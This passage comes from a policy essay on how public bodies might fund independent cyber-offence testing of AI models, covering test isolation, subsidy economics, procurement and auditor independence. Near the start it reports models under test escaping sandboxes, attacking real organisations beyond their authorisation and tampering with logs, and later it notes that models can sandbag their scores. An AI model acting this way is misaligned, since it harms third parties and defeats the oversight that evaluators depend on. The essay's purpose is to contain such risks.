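- **A tested boundary.** Before each round of tests, someone tries to reach the internet from inside the environment. The contract names the organisation responsible for this check.
- **More than one barrier.** OpenAI now aims to ensure that breaking one service doesn't by itself let a model reach the internet. Any software that agents share needs particular attention, because OpenAI's agents used it both to get out and to communicate.
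- **Separate runs.** Each run has its own passwords, which expire when it ends, and agents can't leave files where others will find them.
- **Accurate instructions.** The evaluator tells the model which systems it may attack, and never claims that the internet is unavailable without checking. Fictional companies don't share names with real ones.
- **A way to give up.** The model can report that a task seems impossible, and the scoring doesn't reward it for going outside the exercise.
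- **Live monitoring.** Someone has the authority to stop a test immediately. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
- **Protected records.** Logs go somewhere the model can't alter them. Greenblatt reports that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs, and noze that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were fakes.
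- **Prompt notification.** The evaluator tells the funder, the developer and anyone affected. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions, so evaluators can't rely on victims to raise the alarm.

Instructions are the easiest of these measures to add and the least reliable. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of which systems were in scope would probably have kept its models off the internet. But some of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face despite acknowledging that this was arguably unauthorised. Instructions should therefore supplement the physical and technical barriers, and no test should depend on the model following them.

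A funder would also have to decide when a test needs the internet. Real attackers use it to look up documentation and download tools, so testing a model without it may make the model look weaker than it is. For many tests, the evaluator could provide stored copies of the relevant websites and tools, which the model could use without being able to contact anyone. A live connection might still be justified for a few tests, with a short list of permitted sites and a person watching throughout.

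Live monitoring would be the hardest condition for small groups to meet. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least five full-time staff, allowing for holidays. The median British security firm has fewer than five people in cyber roles. Automatic alerts or testing only during office hours would reduce the work, but someone qualified would still have to respond quickly. Even OpenAI, with far more staff, let a test continue after an alert.

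Strict isolation rules could therefore exclude many of the small groups whose ideas a funder wants. To avoid this, the funder could pay for a shared testing facility, perhaps at AISI or a national laboratory, with its own monitoring staff and agreements with developers. Small groups would build and debug their tests on open models in ordinary isolated environments, then send the tests to the facility to be run on the most capable models. The groups would have less freedom to experiment with prompts and tools during those runs, so the facility would need to let them observe, read the records and ask for changes.

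## Whether public bodies should pay third parties

When a company releases a model without noticing its hacking ability, much of any resulting harm may fall on hospitals, utilities and small businesses that never bought the model. The company still has reasons to test, since it could lose customers or face lawsuits, but it will tend to stop once another test costs more than it saves the company, which is too early from the public's point of view.

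Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a model with a dangerous ability would cost outsiders £200 million and the developer £10 million. A new cyber range would cost £1 million and lower the chance of such a release by two percentage points.

- Value to the developer: 2% × £10 million = £0.2 million
- Value to everyone: 2% × £210 million = £4.2 million

The developer wouldn't buy this range, although it is worth four times its price. The argument depends mostly on the two percentage points, which nobody can measure well. They also depend on someone acting on the result. A test that finishes a week after release, or that the company is free to ignore, could be worth almost nothing.

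Independent evaluators alone don't close the gap, because their usual customers are developers. The people who would gain most from a test are scattered and can't easily pool their money to buy one. Anyone can also copy a published testing method without paying its inventor. This is a better reason to subsidise methods, software and measurements of human performance than to subsidise the hacking tasks themselves, which lose their value once models have trained on them.

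These arguments don't show that taxpayers should pay. Thurnherr and colleagues accept that AI companies could reasonably bear most of the cost, since the companies gain most from advanced models, but they worry about companies also doing the evaluation work. A developer can choose easy tests or interpret the results generously, and researchers have shown that a model can be trained or prompted to hide an ability or hit a chosen score. A government could instead charge the companies and choose who builds the evaluations.

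Picking several groups improves coverage of possible attacks. If a single group has a 60% chance of thinking of the attack that turns out to matter, three such groups working independently have a 94% chance that at least one of them does. The chance is lower if the groups read the same public reports and hire the same experts. Several groups can also replicate each other's results, which is how evaluators find out whether a surprising score came from the model or from a mistake in the set-up.

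Independence from developers matters too. Stein and colleagues expect auditors chosen by the company they audit to be lenient, because they want the company to choose them again. The best evidence they cite is from outside AI. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to polluting factories at random, paid them from a central pool and had others re-check some readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

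Evaluators of AI models may not respond in quite the same way. An inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again, but no measurement of a model's danger is as definite. This makes leniency harder to catch, which if anything strengthens the case for not letting developers choose their evaluators.

### Skilled firms with paying customers

The memo treats existing expertise as a reason to fund third parties, but an economist might see it as a reason not to. Governments subsidise new industries because nobody has the skills yet and no private investor will wait for them to develop. Security testing is an old industry, and some of its AI specialists don't need public help to get started because they can easily raise private money. Irregular, for example, announced in September 2025 that it had raised $80 million from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures.

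Public money buys more when the expertise already exists, because a funder can pay for a well-built cyber range without first training the people who build it. But this doesn't mean public funding is necessary, since the range might be built without it.

Whether public money would add anything depends on the kind of testing. The Frontier Model Forum's report on third-party assessments describes three things that outsiders can do for a developer. They can confirm that the developer's own tests were sound, test the model by methods they choose, or provide skills and staff the developer lacks. Companies have an obvious reason to buy extra skills and staff, and some reason to buy confirmation, which reassures customers. Public money would add most to tests that outsiders design, because companies have the least reason to pay for a test they don't control and whose result might delay a product.

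Public funding would also add a lot where there is no customer. The developer of an open-weight model in another country may have no interest in paying for a British cyber range, and once the model is out, no single company is responsible for finding out what it can do. Timing human experts on week-long tasks also lacks a natural customer, because it helps everyone who tracks progress but doesn't make any particular product look better.

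When a public body knows what it wants and several firms can supply it, a contract usually makes more sense than a grant. In Britain, DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records 18 bids for a contract to support AISI's work in these two areas, 13 of them from small or medium-sized firms. DSIT, AISI's parent department, used an existing list of approved AI suppliers, so the bidders had already completed some of the paperwork.

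Eighteen is a good number of bids, but organisations that bid for a broad research contract can't necessarily build the hardest tests. A narrower contract can have only one possible supplier. According to a notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, a review of AISI's risk assessment methods went to the non-profit SaferAI without competition, for what the notice called technical reasons.

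If very few people can do a job and all of them are busy, extra money mostly moves them from one buyer to another. Suppose twenty people can build a realistic attack on a particular type of industrial controller. A large grant might raise their fees, or take some of them away from protecting real factories, without producing many more tests. A funder would do better to pay for apprentices to work alongside the specialists, or to buy out a few weeks of time from people who don't normally work on AI.

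### Who has paid, and for what

Public records show a few sizeable contracts, some very small grants and no large public programme devoted to funding independent cyber tests.

Developers have paid for some outside work collectively. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026), who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told a congressional subcommittee that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations since its founding nearly three years earlier. The Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. If they alone had provided the money, each would have contributed an average of roughly $600,000 per year for all AI security work, not just cyber.

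That figure excludes what each company spends on its own tests and contractors, which is probably much more. It is still a small amount of money for work that no single developer controls. Meserole himself told Congress that many public cyber benchmarks were close to useless for telling models apart, and called for harder ones and a wider range of evaluators.

Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, supported the Stanford team behind Cybench, one of the benchmarks that are now too easy for the best models. Meserole reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every task in it. A successful grant to build a benchmark can therefore still leave evaluators needing a new one within two years, so funders who want a lasting measure also have to pay for its upkeep.

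The Lyptus study is the best example of what a small grant can do. Sean Peters had been spending about a day and a half a week on this kind of research. He asked for $32,000 on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects directly, so that he could work on it four days a week for three months. Joel Becker gave him the full amount, largely because his colleagues at METR were excited by Peters's earlier work.

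Peters later estimated that two grants had put about $70,000 into the published cyber research. His rounded breakdown adds up to slightly more:

| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Salaries | $50,000 |
| Use of AI models | $10,000 |
| Security professionals who took part | $10,000 |
| Infrastructure, tools and operations | $5,000 |

The ten professionals cost about $1,000 each, so a small sum paid for one of the few public comparisons of this kind. The project overran and needed a further grant, and another line of research Peters had started, on monitoring models for covert attacks, didn't lead to a finished product. These risks are normal for an early grant, and a funder can afford several failures at this price.

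Becker chose Peters quickly, relying on people who understood the subject. But a funder who backs researchers his colleagues admire, to extend his own organisation's method, is unlikely to find someone who thinks the method is wrong. A public programme would need reviewers from more than one school of thought.

AISI has spent its money mostly through contracts. The competition, which drew 18 bids, ended in July 2025 with an award to Rethink Priorities UK, part of a research non-profit better known for work on animal welfare and charitable giving. DSIT first estimated the contract at £2.5 million but recorded a final value of £5 million. Quality counted for 70% of the score, price for 20% and social value for 10%.

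The choice of winner suggests that AISI wanted research and management skills as well as hacking ability, though the notice doesn't identify the people who would do the work. The published description could cover evaluations, studies of risk and possible safeguards. It doesn't show how much of the £5 million went into cyber tests, or how good those tests were.

Spending totals can easily mislead. In a smaller award, DSIT paid RAND Europe £348,959 for six months' work on ways to identify and monitor the risks of using AI in critical infrastructure (DSIT, 2026). This work could help a grid operator, but it doesn't test whether a model can attack a grid. The AI Security Institute's list of university-led projects is closer to the grants the memo discusses, but it names work on investment strategies, public-sector AI and training people to build safe machinery, none of it closely related to offensive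 hacking.

The clearest example of a public body buying cyber misuse tests is the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. In 2025 it sought contractors for work worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. It divided the work into six lots. The largest, for cyber offence, was worth €2 million, according to *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025).

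The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), requires the winner to hold workshops with the AI Office to produce threat models and thresholds, build new tests that stay private to the Commission, and fit existing public tests into the same scheme. The winner must also write a standard procedure for assessing risk, brief officials on new developments, and carry out red-teaming and uplift studies on request.

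That is a great deal of work for €2 million. The winners of the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks have a three-year plan. If the cyber contract also runs for three years, it provides about €670,000 a year, which several partners may have to share.

SamuelK, who works for a company that helps organisations bid for EU contracts, complained that these contracts usually go to the same consultants, who know the paperwork but not the subject. He advised organisations with fewer than 15 people to find a partner. The biological and nuclear lot turned out better than he feared. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes a consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, with SecureBio and SaferAI as partners and three specialist subcontractors. A small organisation could join such a consortium without handling the whole bid.

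SecureBio (2026) counts this as its second major government contract for such tests, after one from CAISI. SecureBio and the Centre for the Governance of AI, one of the subcontractors, both have links to people who wrote the Oxford memo. Since the memo, both groups have won public money through a competition to build tests for biology.

### Seven ways to pay

A public body could use any of several arrangements. Levies and mandates mainly determine who pays, while the others determine who does the work, so the two kinds can be combined. The ratings in this table are judgements.

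| Arrangement | Independence from developers | Speed | Quality control | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | High if developers don't provide the money | Fast for small sums | Weak once the money is paid | Poor for classified work |
| Contracts | High if the public body chooses the builder | Often slow to award | Good if the buyer can judge the work | Good with the right terms |
| Prizes | High | Slow to design, then many people start at once | Good only if success is easy to check | Poor |
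| FFRDCs | High, though they depend on government | Fairly fast under an existing agreement | Good | Very good |
| In-house work | High, though staff may move to developers | Slow to hire, then fast | Depends on the staff | Very good |
| Industry levy | Depends on who spends the money | Slow, because it usually needs a law | Depends on who spends the money | Depends on who spends the money |
| Mandated developer tests | Low | Fast, since the developer has the model | Hard to verify | Good, except from the developer |

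A serious weakness of contracts is that models can improve substantially before one is awarded. The EU opened its tender in May 2025, and FAR.AI announced its win nine months later. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated early in 2026, models would have gone from two-hour tasks to nearly eight-hour ones in that time. A contract should therefore specify the skill to be tested but leave the difficulty open, and reserve money for harder versions.

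Grants avoid some of this delay. A funder can give ten groups £50,000 each to try an idea, then offer contracts to the two or three whose tests work. The funder gives up control in the first stage but risks little money. Grants are a poor way to pay for anything that has to run before a release, because a university group can miss a deadline without breaking its agreement.

Prizes suit problems whose solutions are easy to check. Meserole mentions a 2024 challenge run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which an AI system found and repaired a flaw in the SQLite database software. Judges can check that a repair works, but they would find it much harder to judge, on the closing date, whether a cyber range predicts real attacks.

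A prize for individual tasks might still work. The organiser could pay for any task that two independent experts solve by the intended route and that no current model solves in 20 attempts. Some people might submit tasks that defeat models for reasons unrelated to hacking, such as a badly drawn login screen, so someone would have to check why each task was difficult. Prizes would also be unsuitable for tasks that must stay secret, because entrants would know the tasks they submitted.

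Running evaluations in-house keeps knowledge inside the public body, including the knowledge it needs to buy outside work competently. The AI Office is recruiting technology specialists whose tasks may include building benchmarks and running evaluations, according to EU Careers (2026). But European governments struggle to compete for such people. The Future of Life Institute newsletter quotes Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser who helped draft the AI Act, describing most member states as "almost broke" and losing technical staff to better-paid jobs in industry.

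Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) are the natural choice when a test needs staff with security clearances and secure buildings but the government wants some distance from its own agencies. They are an expensive choice for simpler work, such as writing website-hacking puzzles, which many ordinary firms could do.

An industry levy addresses the unfairness of making taxpayers pay for developers' risks. Stein and colleagues recommend funding public testers and outside auditors through a mix of public budgets and industry fees. In nuclear power, one of the industries they studied, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers most of its budget from the companies it oversees. If six developers had split the EU tender equally, each would have paid about €1.5 million, a small sum for a leading AI company.

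A levy protects testers' independence only if the companies paying it can't control how the money is spent. Companies might threaten to oppose the levy if testers are too harsh, or ask for seats on the committee that awards grants. A law that fixed the fee and barred companies from withholding it after a bad result would remove much of that influence. The law would also need a rule for open-weight developers that earn little from their models.

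The other half of the memo's recommendation is to require developers to run tests themselves. Developers have the earliest access to a model and know how to get the best performance from it, so exempting them would waste that advantage. To keep developers honest, Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that companies could register a test before running it, which would stop them from quietly dropping one that went badly. Companies could also give the government a full report and publish a redacted one.

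A public body could also check the developer's results by reserving a fifth of the tasks and running them itself. If a model scored 30% on the developer's run and 70% on similar tasks in the public body's run, the developer would need to explain the difference. Running a fifth of the tasks takes far fewer staff than running them all, and the developer never sees the reserved tasks in advance.

### What could go wrong with the money

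Some grants will produce bad tests. An inexperienced team might leave an unintended shortcut in a cyber range or score a model's refusal as a lack of skill. The funder can withhold part of the payment until a second team has solved the tasks and looked for easier routes, and it can require documentation good enough for someone else to repeat the test. A public body that funds third parties still needs its own technical staff to understand the results.

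Several groups may also build much the same thing. Building the same Windows office network twice is mostly waste, though two independent designs for testing ransomware are useful because their results can differ. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes a sensible approach to duplication for a different platform, which will test AI for cyber defence. It gives priority to adapting existing ranges and plans new ones only for sectors that have none. A funder of misuse tests could likewise supply a common network and pay competing groups to design the attacks.

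Developers can influence tests without paying the testers, by offering better access to evaluators they like, hiring an evaluator's staff, or shaping the rules. The Future of Life Institute newsletter describes an investigation by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, into the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice. They found that US companies made up nearly half of the organisations invited to special workshops for model providers, while civil society groups had less access. The Commission maintained that everyone had an equal chance to take part.

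The Commission now plans to propose criteria for who counts as a third-party evaluator under that Code. Developers have useful experience to offer, but they also have a reason to prefer criteria that only their current suppliers can meet. A public funder can limit developers' influence by negotiating access to models for all its evaluators together, as the memo suggests. A company that disliked one group's findings would then have to argue with the government instead of a small supplier.

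Many capable evaluators also sell services to AI developers. Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) argues that private companies shouldn't decide who gets to prepare for dangerous models, and calls for the US government to commission tests from third parties. Scale would be an obvious candidate for that work, and it has served leading AI developers since 2023. Meta bought 49% of it in 2025. Scale's proposal that third parties build and run the tests while agencies interpret the results is reasonable, but Scale isn't a neutral judge of how impartial those third parties would be.

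Banning these firms would remove some of the best test builders from a small field. The risk also depends on the job. A firm that relies on OpenAI's business can write a good test task, since others can check it, but it shouldn't decide whether an OpenAI model is safe. A funder could require bidders to disclose their clients and owners, and bar them from judging models made by either. Firms that sell training data to developers need a further restriction, because a private test task that ended up in that data would no longer be a valid test.

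The Gujarat example suggests that a public body with several qualified evaluators could also assign them to models by lot and pay them a fixed fee. A developer then couldn't reward a lenient evaluator by hiring it again for evaluations, even if the developer still bought other services from it.

The subsidy might pay for tests that developers would have bought anyway. In the invented range example from earlier, each pound spent returned £4.20 to society. If a share *d* of the public money replaces private spending, each public pound returns £4.20 × (1 − *d*), which stays above £1 as long as *d* is below about 76%. Public funding can therefore be worthwhile even when it displaces quite a lot of private money, provided the tests are as valuable as assumed. If a test returned only £1.50 per pound, the net benefit would disappear once a third of the public money replaced private spending.

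Funders can limit how much public money replaces private money by asking applicants who else would pay for the work. Developers should pay for routine testing of their new commercial models before release. Tests for open-weight models, replications of flattering results and measurements of how long experts take on very long tasks are less likely to have another funder.

Liability is a less obvious reason to offer public support. Thurnherr and colleagues worried that legal uncertainty would push small evaluators into unfair contracts, and suggested that public bodies might temporarily take on their liability. After the incidents of 2026, in which models under test attacked real organisations, a small firm might reasonably refuse the work without this cover. But full cover would give the firm less reason to be careful. The public body could instead cover only large losses, leaving the evaluator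 to pay the first part of any claim, or the whole claim if nobody had checked that the network was isolated.

The memo recommends several funders partly so that a public testing body doesn't become a "single point of failure". The reported order to CAISI to stop publishing its assessments illustrates this danger. But a third party that gets all its income from one government could stop publishing at the same time, if its grant ends or the terms require permission to publish. Funding from a second source and a right to publish after a fixed delay would reduce that risk.

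### Audits and tests are different products

Illinois and California adopted AI audit laws in 2026. In September, according to the Associated Press, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes outside auditors. These measures should increase demand for people who audit AI companies, but that is a different job from building a cyber test.

Stein and colleagues separate audits of a company's governance, audits of its security and evaluations of its models. A governance auditor mostly examines documents, and might ask who approved a release, whether the company ran the tests in its published policy, and what it did about the results. An experienced compliance auditor could do this well without being able to break into a computer system.

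A company could pass such an audit with worthless cyber tests. If its policy promised forty CTF puzzles, the auditor would confirm that it ran forty, even if every recent model had solved them all. Only someone who knew the field would point out that the puzzles had become too easy to be useful.

The two jobs overlap when an auditor examines the quality of the tests. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a methodology review, and gives the example of checking whether CTF exercises measure real attacking ability or "merely puzzle-solving skills". An audit rule that required such a review would create work for cyber evaluation specialists, and might encourage developers to buy better tests before an audit. A rule that covered only governance would mainly benefit accountancy and law firms, and might draw technical people away from building tests.

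Who hires the auditor matters under either kind of rule. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, the new demand for audits will strengthen the customer relationship that makes evaluators lenient. This risk is especially high under a voluntary accord, because a company unhappy with its auditor can look for another or leave the accord.

The EU's rules address testing more directly. The Commission says its Code of Practice requires providers of the most advanced models to involve qualified, independent outsiders in evaluating them, and to send any resulting reports to the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. This gives developers a reason to pay for outside tests they might otherwise skip.

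The Commission also wants more evaluators to choose from, since most of the leading ones are outside the EU. It plans to support a European evaluation capacity from 2027, which must cover cybersecurity. Like the memo, it argues partly from existing expertise, citing Europe's "top-level cybersecurity specialists". The new body would evaluate models and help developers comply with the Code, but it wouldn't certify them.

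Public money could be used to set up that body, and developers could pay for each test. This would divide the cost fairly, but the body would still compete for the developers' business. The Commission could prevent this by setting the fees and assigning evaluators to models itself.
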